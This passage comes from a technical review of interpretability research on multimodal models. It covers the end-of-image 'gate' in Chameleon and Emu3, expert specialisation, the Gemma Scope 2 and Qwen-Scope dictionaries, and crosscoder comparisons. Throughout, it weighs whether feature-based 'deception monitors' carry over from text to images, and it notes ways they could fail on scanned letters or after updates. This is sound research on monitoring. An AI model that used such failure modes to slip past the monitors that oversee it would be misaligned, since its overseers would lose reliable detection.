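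The VQAv2 questions are also a poor test of whether a model can still use the image. When text tokens in Pixtral and VILA-U could not attend to image tokens, both models could barely write captions, yet they still scored 0.37 and 0.39 on VQAv2, probably by guessing from the wording of the questions. Emu3's scores of 0.42 and 0.48 may therefore include a lot of guessing. The table has no condition that blocks the gate and the image tokens at once, which would show how well each model does without the image.

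### Swapping one animal for another

Blocking a token can damage a model in ways unrelated to the information the token carries, so Serra and colleagues ran a more specific test with activation patching. They chose ten pairs of animals, such as flamingo and great grey owl, with 100 pictures of each. They recorded the end-of-image token's activation on a picture of one animal and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a picture of the other. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two animals.

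At the best layers, the inserted animal won in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and about 75% in Emu3. Everything else in the prompt, including all the image tokens, still came from the original picture. To measure the effect on the whole prediction, the researchers also added up the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible next token, one from the patched run and one from an ordinary run on the inserted animal:

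$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

The similarity between the two predictions, which is 1 if they are identical, peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The same edit had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

This is the most convincing part of the study because it shows that the token determines what kind of animal the model reports. It also suggests that a deception monitor for Chameleon could read this one token instead of over a thousand image tokens.

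It is uncertain whether that would work. The kind of animal is a single fact about the whole picture, whereas a deceptive letter contains many details that one vector may not preserve. Serra and colleagues also compared ordinary image tokens with text tokens, but did not report which of the two the end-of-image token is closer to. A dictionary trained on text might describe that token quite well if it lies near the text tokens, but could fail for the same reasons it fails on image tokens if it lies elsewhere.

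### Three explanations that overlap

Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors together produce the gate: training the model to generate images as well as text, training it from scratch, and using an image tokenizer that captures local appearance rather than meaning. The six models let them rule out only some combinations of these factors.

| Model | Started from a text-only model? | Image input | Generates images? | Relies on the gate? |
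|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | No | Codes for local appearance | Yes | Yes |
| Emu3 | No | Codes for local appearance | Yes | Partly |
| VILA-U | Yes | Codes with text-aligned information | Yes | No |
| Janus | Yes | Text-aligned encoder | Yes | No |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Yes | Text-aligned encoder | No | No |
| Pixtral | Yes | Continuous image encoder | No | No |

Janus and VILA-U generate images but don't rely on the gate, so generating images is not enough to produce it. VILA-U also turns images into discrete codes and learns to predict them, much as Chameleon does, so using discrete codes is not enough either.

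The other two factors always occur together in this sample. Both models trained from scratch use codes for local appearance, and no model built from a text-only model does. The gate could therefore come from learning both modalities at once, from having to build up meaning from textures, or from the combination.

If the type of tokenizer causes the gate, Gemini 3 Pro may not have one. It outputs only text, and Google has not described its image input. Serra and colleagues say they did not study native models with continuous image input, so their results don't cover Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 either.

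*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that could help separate the factors. Its developers extended a text-only model with 131,072 image codes, but the released version can output only text. A gate in Apertus 1.5 would show that a gate can form without training from scratch. The comparison would still depend on the tokenizer. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that how well a tokenizer reconstructs pictures can diverge from how well a model learns its tokens alongside text, so two models with discrete codes may differ just because of their tokenizers. A cleaner experiment would use the same tokenizer in two models, one trained from scratch and one built from a text-only model.

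### Which Emu3?

This study used a modified version of Emu3 rather than a released one. After pretraining, Emu3's developers had made separate versions for generating images and for understanding them. Serra and colleagues wanted one model that did both, like Chameleon, so they fine-tuned the image-generation version on about 190,000 examples. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

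This choice may have affected the results. In the last stage of training the generation version, the developers counted only errors on image tokens. In pretraining, they also put the caption before the picture by default, reversing the order in a portion of the data. So the model may have had fairly little practice at using a picture to predict text before Serra and colleagues fine-tuned it.

Their fine-tuning data also came partly from VQAv2 and MS-COCO, two of the datasets they later tested on, though from the training portions. Testing the version of Emu3 released for image understanding would show whether the partial gate comes from pretraining or from their fine-tuning. The results would also better reflect how Emu3 behaves when people use it to answer questions.

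### Fine-tuning that removes the gate

Serra and colleagues then tried to make Chameleon-7B and Emu3 less dependent on the gate. They fine-tuned both on 15,000 examples while preventing text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token, so the models had to get information about the image from elsewhere. The fine-tuning took fewer than 120 steps of 128 examples each.

Before this training, blocking the gate greatly reduced performance, especially on captions. Afterwards, both models did nearly as well with the gate blocked as with it open, and their performance with it open stayed about the same. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same data without blocking anything. Those models still depended on the gate, so the change came from the blocking, not the extra examples.

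The paper describes the gate as "a structural consequence" of training a model this way, but the fine-tuning result suggests that Chameleon learned it in pretraining and that a short period of different training can change it. The image tokens must still have contained much of the information the text tokens needed, or so little training could not have taught the models to use it.

A company that finds a gate in an open model therefore shouldn't assume that a proprietary model with a similar design has one, since developers usually train proprietary models much further after pretraining. Even in the same model, a monitor that reads only the end-of-image token could stop working after an update. Serra and colleagues don't report whether image and text activations also moved closer together, so it is unclear whether removing the gate would make text features more useful on images.

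### Later evidence

No published study appears to have replicated the gate experiments on other natively multimodal models, though some later studies are relevant to parts of the argument.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines Qwen3-VL-4B, which outputs only text. The final token did not need to attend to the picture because earlier text tokens had already taken in the information. Some blocks had smaller effects than expected, and the paper suggests that information may have flowed through special tokens that the experiment did not block. Special tokens may therefore matter in more models than Chameleon and Emu3, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

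Later evidence on the modality gap is mixed. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that models with a single vocabulary avoid the gap because words and image codes get their vectors from the same embedding layer. But Chameleon has this design, and its image and text tokens are still nearly perpendicular. An embedding layer is a table with a row for each token, and sharing a table doesn't force the rows for image codes to resemble the rows for words. The argument could still hold if the gap is defined by something other than the angle between tokens.

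*TorchUMM* (2026) reports that a more unified design doesn't necessarily reduce the gap. It compares models that both understand and generate pictures. Each model responds to a prompt with both a picture and text, then reads both back in. The paper measures alignment by how much closer matching pairs are than mismatched ones. OmniGen2 had the strongest alignment, although its design was the least unified. Comparing with mismatched pairs is better than using a plain cosine, but a model that draws badly would also score low, since its picture would not really match its text.

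Training sparse autoencoders on Chameleon or Emu3 would be the most useful way to test whether images and text share features, but no one appears to have published this experiment. Ordinary sparse autoencoders would probably learn separate features for the same concept in images and text, as they do in CLIP. The matching-pursuit method in *From Flat to Hierarchical* may suit Chameleon better because it tends to capture the modality first and then the concept.

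Researchers could also use Chameleon to test persistence fairly directly, which none of these studies attempted. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Chameleon and Llama 2 both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and Liang and colleagues describe the two model families as similar in text performance. Researchers could train a dictionary on each model using the same text and count how many features in one have a counterpart in the other. Images might not be the cause of a low match rate, since Chameleon was also trained on different text and far more of it.

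## How jointly trained models divide their capacity between text and images

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from vision-adapted models in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference keeps their image and text representations so far apart. Researchers can separate such factors by pretraining many fairly small models and changing one part of the design at a time. So far they have measured how well these models predict text and which parameters process each modality, but they haven't compared the models' features.

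### Early and late fusion from scratch

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 natively multimodal models, mostly with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters active per token. Some were early-fusion models, and the rest were late-fusion models, which have a separate image encoder.

The loss $L$ measures how badly a model predicts the next text token. For both designs, the lowest loss at a given amount of training compute $C$ fell at almost the same rate:

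$$L \propto C^{-0.049}$$

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. For GPT-3, a text-only model, the published exponent relating loss to compute is −0.048. Early fusion did slightly better than late fusion at small sizes, and the difference shrank as the models grew. After fine-tuning on questions about images, 1.5-billion-parameter versions averaged 47.6 with early fusion and 46.8 with late fusion on visual tests.

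A separate encoder gave no inherent advantage, so a proprietary model's good performance on images is no clue to whether it has one.

The researchers also compared training from scratch with starting from a text-only model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text and images. This is unsurprising, since plain text made up only 10% of the usual training mixture.

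### Learned and fixed routing

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single block of neurons in a layer with many blocks, called experts. A small learned network called a router sends each token to one or a few of them. Gemini 3 Pro has this design, so how experts divide up text and images may matter for proprietary models too.

Shukor and colleagues gave each layer eight experts and let the router pick one per token. They compared this with a fixed rule that sent image tokens to an image expert and text tokens to a text expert. The learned router did clearly better on captions and mixed documents. But the fixed version seems to have had only one expert per modality, so part of the learned router's advantage may come from having more experts to choose from.

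The experts specialised even though nothing told the router which tokens were images. If a share $p$ of an expert's tokens are text, its specialisation score is

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An expert's specialization score is 0 if it processes text and images equally, 0.53 if 90% of what it processes is text, and 1 if it processes only one of them. In a model with a billion active parameters, the average score was high in the early layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones. The semantic hub hypothesis would predict the fall in the middle, though an expert can process both modalities without representing the same concepts in both.

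*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why fixed assignment does worse than learned assignment, even though experts end up dividing the work by modality anyway. In the starting model, text and images shared the same neurons in every layer. Giving each modality its own neurons helped, lowering the perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13. (A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.) Changing the image encoder lowered it to 15.06, and then replacing the fixed split with a mixture of experts lowered it to 12.49.

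A learned router can separate text and images in layers where that reduces the loss and let them share experts elsewhere. A fixed rule separates them in every layer and fixes in advance how many parameters each one gets. Free routing can therefore outperform a fixed rule and still produce experts that specialize in text or images. But the fall to 12.49 overstates the benefit of free routing, because the mixture of experts used the same compute per token but had many more parameters in total.

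Guiding the router slightly may still help. Tong and colleagues reserved one always-active expert for each modality and let the router choose the others. Perplexity was 14.785, compared with 14.802 when the router chose every expert, a difference too small to mean much by itself. *Soft Modality Guided Expert Specialization in MoE VLMs* (2026) reports larger gains from biasing the router towards experts that suit each modality. Across four vision-language models, scores rose by 0.9% on multimodal tasks and 4.2% on language-only tasks.

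### Text experts and vision experts

Tong and colleagues then examined which experts a larger model used. It had 13.5 billion parameters, with 256 experts in each of its 16 layers, and used 16 experts (about 1.5 billion parameters in total) on each token. They trained it from scratch on a trillion tokens, half text and the rest video, captioned images and a small amount of navigation data. A frozen, pretrained encoder supplied the image tokens. The model could also generate images, by gradually removing noise instead of predicting codes as Chameleon does.

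To classify the experts, the researchers ran held-out web text and images through the model and recorded how often the router picked each expert. If $R_{\text{text}}$ and $R_{\text{image}}$ are the rates at which it picked an expert for text and image tokens, the expert's score is

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{image}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{image}}}$$

Tong and colleagues score each expert by comparing how often the router picks it for text tokens and for image tokens. The score is the text rate minus the image rate, divided by their sum, so an expert picked for 12% of text tokens and 3% of image tokens scores $(12-3)/(12+3) = 0.6$. They call an expert a text expert if it scores above 0.5, a vision expert if it scores below −0.5, and multimodal otherwise. An expert therefore counts as a text or vision expert when one rate is more than three times the other.

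Most of the model's 4,096 experts were text experts. They dominated the early layers, and vision and multimodal experts became more common in deeper layers. Tong and colleagues plot the number of each kind by layer but don't state the totals. They conclude that the model first processes the modalities with separate parameters and combines them later. The model learned almost all of this division during training, although the appendix mentions one modality-specific expert that was part of the design.

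The large share of text experts is surprising because a penalty during training pushed the router to use all experts equally. Tong and colleagues explain it with separate scaling experiments on models without experts. The best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.47}$ for language and $C^{0.37}$ for vision. With ten times the compute, the best size would grow by a factor of about 3.0 for language and 2.3 for vision, with more of the extra compute for vision going to data. If language gains more from extra parameters, it makes sense for the router to assign it more experts.

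The two studies agree that early layers are specialised, but they describe the last layers differently. This is partly because they measure specialisation differently. Shukor and colleagues' score counts text and image specialists alike, so it could rise in the last layers even as text experts become rarer there. The models also differ, since those of Shukor and colleagues output only text and have far fewer experts. There is little reason to expect specialisation to vary with depth in the same way in every natively multimodal model.

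Specialists also appear in released models. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes the same outcome in Aria, whose router also has no rule about modality. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) gives counts for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a released vision-language model. It groups experts by the share of their activations that come from text tokens, and finds two peaks:

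| Share of activations from text | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0–5% | 462 |
| 60–65% | 433 |

The first group processes almost only images. The second processes more text than images, but images still account for more than a third of its activations. If there are equal numbers of text and image tokens, Tong and colleagues' definition of a text expert requires a text share above 75%, so they would class all 433 as multimodal. In this model, the experts that mostly handle text are much less specialised in it than the early layers of Tong and colleagues' model would suggest.

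### What images do to text ability

If images and text compete for the same parameters, training on images could make a model worse at text. Image captions could also affect its performance on text, because they are an unusual kind of text.

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of multimodal data. Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on held-out web text. Adding captioned images from the web gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures they tried. On an internal collection of notes, which is less like the training text, all the mixtures did somewhat worse than the text-only model.

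They suspect that the captions cause most of the harm. In a further comparison of three caption sources, captions less like ordinary web text tended to raise perplexity more. Three sources are too few to establish this, but the result for uncaptioned video also supports their explanation.

At a training budget of $10^{21}$ operations, the perplexities were close:

| Design | Test text | Text-only model | Multimodal model |
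|---|---|---|---|
| Without experts | Web text | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Without experts | Internal notes | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Mixture of experts | Web text | 12.0 | 12.3 |

The researchers' models without mixture-of-experts layers had separate neurons for text and images by default. This protects text from some of the interference that could occur in models such as Chameleon, where text and image tokens pass through the same neurons. The results therefore show that joint training can leave text ability almost intact, but not that it does in every design.

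In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much more compute a model needs to match a text-only model on text when it also trains on multimodal data. Their group, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is separate from the one that proposed the semantic hub. They fitted curves to the losses of models trained with different amounts of multimodal data. With 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token, matching a text-only model's loss on text took about 16.9% more total compute. Adding the multimodal tokens to the text-only model's full training run would take 30% more. The mixed model therefore needed $1.169/1.3 \approx 90\%$ as much compute on plain text, so the multimodal data seems to have replaced a little of the plain text. The saving may not come from the images, because the multimodal data also includes captions and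 documents.

The group's next study, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), tested the effect of images separately from that of the text around them. At each of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, the researchers trained two models on the same 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data. One model received the images, while the other received the same blank vector in place of every image patch. Both read the same captions in the same order.

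At the same size and compute, the two models' losses on plain text never differed by more than 0.13%. Their average scores on 15 language tests were also close. Because both models were trained on the same captions, these results give better evidence than the earlier comparisons did that images themselves do little harm to text learning.

Training on images made a difference on spatial problems posed entirely in words. The largest model scored 44.25% with images in training and 39.87% without. On Blocksworld, which requires planning how to rearrange a stack of blocks, it scored 27.6% with images and 21.0% without. Five of the six model sizes did better with images, but the gap didn't grow steadily with size, and it's unclear from the study whether the gap would recur if the researchers retrained the models from different random starting values.

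Two models can therefore predict text equally well but differ in what they can do with it. A feature for "left of" might differ in a model trained on photographs, even when the model is processing plain text. *More Than Seeing* did not measure internal representations, so the gain could also come from better use of the same features.

### From experts to features

Training adjusts an expert's weights only in response to the tokens that reach it. If an expert in an early layer receives almost no image tokens, images have little direct influence on what it learns. Its neurons could then function much like those in a text-only model trained on the same text. This, together with the small effect of images on text loss, makes it plausible that many features and circuits of text-only models also exist in natively multimodal ones.

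The argument is weaker for the features in a typical dictionary. Researchers usually train dictionaries on the residual stream, which all the experts and attention heads write to. In Tong and colleagues' model, text and images share the attention heads, so images can affect the activations that a text expert receives even if no image token reaches it. A single feature could also depend on several of the 16 experts active on a token. The classification also doesn't identify the concepts those experts represent.

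Similar losses are weak evidence too, because two models can predict text equally well and still represent the same concept in different directions.

Specialisation is more of an obstacle to cross-modal response. Suppose a text expert computes the deception feature when the model reads a typed letter. If the router sends the image tokens of a scanned letter to other experts, those experts would have to learn to write the same direction, or the information would have to reach a text token first. The more the experts specialise by modality, the more likely it is that a detector based on this feature will work on the typed letter but fail on the scan. Models without experts may have a similar problem, since Nikankin and colleagues found largely separate circuits for text and images in Gemma 3.

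None of these studies compares the features of a text-only model with those of a multimodal one, but two of the groups have trained models that would suit such a comparison. Tong and colleagues trained text-only and multimodal mixtures of experts with the same compute. The pairs in *More Than Seeing* are better matched, because only the content of the images differs. Researchers could use these pairs to count the features that survive training on images, with a second blank-image model trained from a different random start as a baseline.

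## Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3: open multimodal models with public feature dictionaries

Wu and colleagues trained small, matched text-only and multimodal models for research. Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 are closer to what companies deploy. Both are open models that learned from images during pretraining, and their developers have published feature dictionaries for them.

### Open no longer means text-only

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team still released separate models for text and for images. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) notes that Qwen3-32B has no vision encoder and processes only text. A separate series, Qwen3-VL, accepts images.

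The two lines merged in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.5*, describes the new series as natively multimodal "via early text-vision fusion". Its benchmark tables use one Qwen3-generation model for the language tests and another, Qwen3-VL, for the image tests, but include Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in both. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen3.5* that the first two models in the series, one open and one proprietary, both accept images.

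| Open model | Year | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Text |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) | 2025 | Text and images, both in pretraining |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Text and images |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Text and images, both in pretraining |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Text and images, both in pretraining |
| Qwen3.6 | 2026 | Text and images |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Text, until Lee and colleagues added an adapter |

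The entries for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 are based on image tests in *Vision2Code* (2026) and *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which don't show when each model learned to use images. *Gestalt* (2026) describes a later Qwen model, Qwen3.8-9B-Distill, as pretrained from scratch on text and images together.

A researcher who picks a recent open model is therefore quite likely to get one that accepts images, even for a text-only study. Some strong models, such as GLM-5.2, are still text-only.

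Qwen's model card lists a separate vision encoder for Qwen3.5, so the model does not use early fusion in the way Chameleon does. For Qwen3.5, the term probably means training on text and visual tokens together. According to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), Qwen3.5 maps the encoder's output into the language model's space once, at the input. Qwen3-VL also adds visual information at several later layers. Qwen3.5 should be easier to study than Qwen3-VL, because whatever its later layers represent about a picture must have come through the earlier ones.

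Alibaba Cloud doesn't say when it introduced images during pretraining. If Qwen3.5 was first trained on text alone, it would be more like a vision-adapted model than its description suggests.

### Two suites of dictionaries

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and the Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in the spring of 2026. The papers *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describe how each team trained its feature dictionaries.

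| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Qwen3 at 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 at 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B |
| Versions | Pretrained and instruction-tuned | Pretrained, except Qwen3.5-27B (instruction-tuned) |
| Layers | All | All |
| Where in each layer | Residual stream, attention output and neuron output | Residual stream |
| Features per dictionary | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
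| Active features per token | About 10 to 150 on average | 50 or 100 |

Gemma Scope 2 is the much larger suite. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The largest dictionaries have a million features and cover only the residual stream at four depths in each model. The suite also has transcoders for every layer, which researchers can use to trace circuits.

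The suites decide which features are active in different ways. In Gemma Scope 2, each feature has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts. If $z_i$ is the feature's score on a token, its activation is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A token can therefore activate many features or none. Qwen-Scope ranks the scores and keeps the top 50 or 100, whatever the token is.

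### Were there images in the training data?

McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries only on text, drawn from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the instruction-tuned models, they trained the dictionaries further on conversations, taking the users' prompts from two public collections and generating the replies with Gemma. Templeton and colleagues also used no images to train their 2024 dictionaries for Claude.

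It is less clear whether Qwen-Scope's training data included images and video. According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, the training data was half a billion tokens sampled from the corresponding model's pretraining data. Qwen3.5's pretraining data included images and video, so the sample could have included them too, but neither the announcement nor the technical report specifies whether it did.

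There are weak signs that Qwen did not include images when training the dictionaries. The technical report's experiments on steering, toxicity and benchmarks all use text, and the example code Qwen published with the 9B dictionaries runs the model on a single typed sentence. But Qwen could have included images in training and still demonstrated the results on text.

Because the weights are public, anyone can test whether the dictionary's training data included images. The test is to run captioned photographs through Qwen3.5-9B and compare the dictionary's reconstruction error on image tokens with its error on the captions. If the errors are similar, and many features are active on pictures but almost never on text, the training data probably included images. A much larger error on pictures would suggest that the dictionary was trained on text alone.

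### What a text-only dictionary can miss

One feature in Google DeepMind's announcement seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. It is similar to the deception alarm, and a company might well try it on a photograph of a fraudulent letter.

Gemma 3 receives the letter as image tokens rather than the text tokens of an email. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the encoder divides the picture into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce a 16 by 16 grid of 256 image tokens. If the letter fills the picture, each token covers a sixteenth of the page's height, or about four lines of print. The scam feature was learned from text tokens, which each stand for a word or part of one, but an image token combines fragments of several lines.

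The thresholds may also be wrong for image tokens, because they were learned from text. Training scaled the activations by a fixed number that gave text activations a standard average size. If activations on image tokens are typically larger or smaller than those on text tokens, a feature can be active on almost every picture or on none.

A dictionary that keeps the top 50 features for each token fails in another way, because even an image token that resembles nothing in the training text gets 50 active features. A picture with 256 tokens would produce 12,800 activations from a dictionary of 65,536 features. Some of the active features would fit the picture by chance, so researchers need to compare them with the features that unrelated pictures activate.

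Neither design can provide features for things people rarely write about, or learn from text alone how a picture changes the activations of the words that follow it.

Researchers have begun to train dictionaries directly on image tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) does this at one layer of a small Gemma 4 model, using 50,000 images with 280 tokens each, or 14 million tokens in total. That is a small fraction of what Qwen-Scope used, so compute is not a major obstacle. But these dictionaries have the opposite limitation, because the model received no text.

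*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trains feature dictionaries on Gemma 3's image encoder instead. The encoder was frozen while the language model trained, so its features are weak evidence of how the language model combines images with text.

Newer community dictionaries can be even narrower. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, uploaded by an individual, covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B but was trained on data from a coding corpus.

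### How a crosscoder compares two models

Qwen-Scope provides feature dictionaries for both the text-only Qwen3 and the natively multimodal Qwen3.5, all trained by one team with the same method. No one appears to have published a comparison of the two sets of features. In the closest work, Batra and colleagues compared vision-adapted models with their text-only parents, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared unrelated language models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

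A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the activations of models A and B on the same text. Leaving out the constant offsets, the crosscoder computes

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_d^A f, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B f$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together. Each feature has one activation but two directions, $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B, so the models don't need to have the same coordinates or even the same width. (Gemma Scope 2 also contains crosscoders, but they combine several layers of a single model.)

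To see whether a feature belongs mainly to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means only model A uses the feature, a value near 0 means only model B does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

Crosscoders are biased towards shared features. Suppose a token has room for one more active feature. A feature that both models have might remove 1 unit of error from each reconstruction, or 2 in total. A feature that only model B has would need to remove more than 2 units from B's reconstruction to be chosen instead. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average score of only 0.89.

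This bias would make features seem to persist more often than they do. A feature that Qwen3.5 learned from photographs and uses only occasionally on text could be missing from the dictionary.

To reduce the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some features for each model and share the rest. The features reserved for model A can't help reconstruct model B, so training doesn't push them to become shared. In a simulation where the correct labels were known, this design found more of the exclusive features but usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive.

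In real models, it found a feature in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected. The ordinary crosscoder found only a single, less exclusive version of the Chinese Communist Party feature.

Researchers choose how many features to reserve, so reserving 5% of the dictionary doesn't show that 5% of the features are exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check the features separately. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a feature's direction, and steer both models with that feature. A language model then rates how similar the effects are. A feature is more likely to be exclusive if its effect doesn't appear in the other model.

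### A comparison of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5

The best pair to compare in Qwen-Scope is probably Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both have activations of 4,096 numbers and dictionaries of 65,536 features at every layer, and both sets of dictionaries come from the pretrained versions of the models.

1. **Run the same text through both models.** Record activations at similar depths, such as layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3 and layer 16 of 32 in Qwen3.5. The models split text into tokens differently, so compare only the positions where both finish a word.

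2. **Match the existing dictionaries.** If $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ in Qwen3 across these positions and $b_j$ that of feature $j$ in Qwen3.5, the best match for feature $i$ has the correlation $m_i = \max_j \text{corr}(a_i, b_j)$. This needs no training.

3. **Train crosscoders on the same activations.** An ordinary crosscoder will tend to overstate how much the models share, and one with reserved features may understate it. Using both would give a rough range.

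4. **Repeat the first three steps with two text-only models.** Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B are the obvious choice, because Jiralerspong and Bricken have already trained a crosscoder on them. They used versions tuned for conversation, so the baseline would need new training on the pretrained versions.

5. **Run images through Qwen3.5.** Take the features that matched on text and test whether they respond to pictures of the same concept, and whether they stay inactive on pictures that look similar but lack it.

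The fourth step matters because no two models have identical features. Suppose 60% of Qwen3's features have a good match in Llama, a text-only model from another company. If 70% have one in Qwen3.5, training on images has not made Qwen3.5 less similar to Qwen3 than Llama is. The image training could still have had some effect, because two models from one team should be more alike than two from different teams. If only 45% have a good match in Qwen3.5, something has changed its features substantially, and training on images is one possible cause.

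Comparing two dictionaries for the same model would give an upper limit on the share of features that can be expected to match between different models. For each layer of Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Scope has one dictionary with 50 active features per token and another with 100. If only 80% of features match between those dictionaries, a 70% match between the two models would be high.

The deception alarm can also be tested directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy that researchers had found in Llama without a dictionary, and translated it into Qwen3-8B through the shared features most similar to it. Steering with the translated direction made Qwen3-8B sycophantic in much the same way. The same procedure could carry a direction for deception from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. If it worked, that would be good evidence that the kind of concept a monitor needs persists from one model to the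 other.

An ordinary crosscoder doesn't suit the image step because it averages the scores from both models, and Qwen3 has no activations for a photograph. Researchers should instead use Qwen3.5's own dictionary and look up which of its features matched one in Qwen3. They should check the image tokens separately from the text tokens that follow, and steer with the features to find out whether they affect the model's description.

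Toxicity would be a convenient first concept to test. Deng and colleagues used 4,000 English examples to pick features that were active more often on toxic text than on clean text. They then flagged a new text as toxic if any of those features was active on any token. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, this method scored above 0.90 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect). Many of the English features also worked in other languages.

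Researchers could select such features in Qwen3.5-9B using typed messages, then test them on screenshots of the same messages. They would have to change the flagging rule, because a screenshot produces hundreds of image tokens with 50 active features each, which makes at least one stray activation almost certain.

### What else changed between the two generations

Images are far from the only difference between the models:

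| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 32 |
| Attention | Full attention in every layer | Full attention in one layer out of four |
| Vocabulary | About 150,000 tokens | About 248,000 tokens |
| Languages | 119 | 201 |

Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in the other three quarters of its layers. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, while linear attention updates a fixed-size summary at each token. An induction head, which attends to a particular earlier position, has no exact equivalent in such a layer. The comparison therefore works better for features than for circuits.

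Qwen3.5's larger vocabulary changes which words are single tokens. A Qwen3 feature that combines a rare word's tokens into its meaning may have no counterpart in Qwen3.5 simply because the word is a single token there. This would mostly affect early layers.

Training data is the hardest difference to control for. Alibaba Cloud describes stricter filtering and more multilingual, scientific and reasoning data for Qwen3.5, but hasn't published either model's training data. A feature would count as exclusive to Qwen3.5 whether it came from photographs or from a language that only Qwen3.5 learned. Researchers could remove some of the features that come from differences in text data by using only English text and checking whether each exclusive feature responds to pictures.

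The dictionaries aren't perfectly matched either. Deng and colleagues left out activations of extreme size, which occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so the filter affected the text-only models more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Deng and colleagues don't give the exact cut-off. New dictionaries trained on public text would avoid this. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already describes such dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but not for Qwen3.5.

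Because of these differences, a high match rate would be more informative than a low one. If most features match despite the new attention design, vocabulary and data, then features are fairly robust to such changes, and images can't have disrupted them much. If few match, it would be unclear whether images or the other changes were responsible. Testing a text-only model with Qwen3.5's attention design would help to separate the effect of that design from the effect of images. Qwen3.5 takes the design from an earlier model, Qwen3-Next, but Qwen-Scope has no dictionaries for that model.

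### The remaining distance to proprietary models

Applying even a clear result from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemini or Claude would be a large extrapolation, partly because of size. Public feature dictionaries exist only for Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters, not for the largest open one, which has 397 billion.

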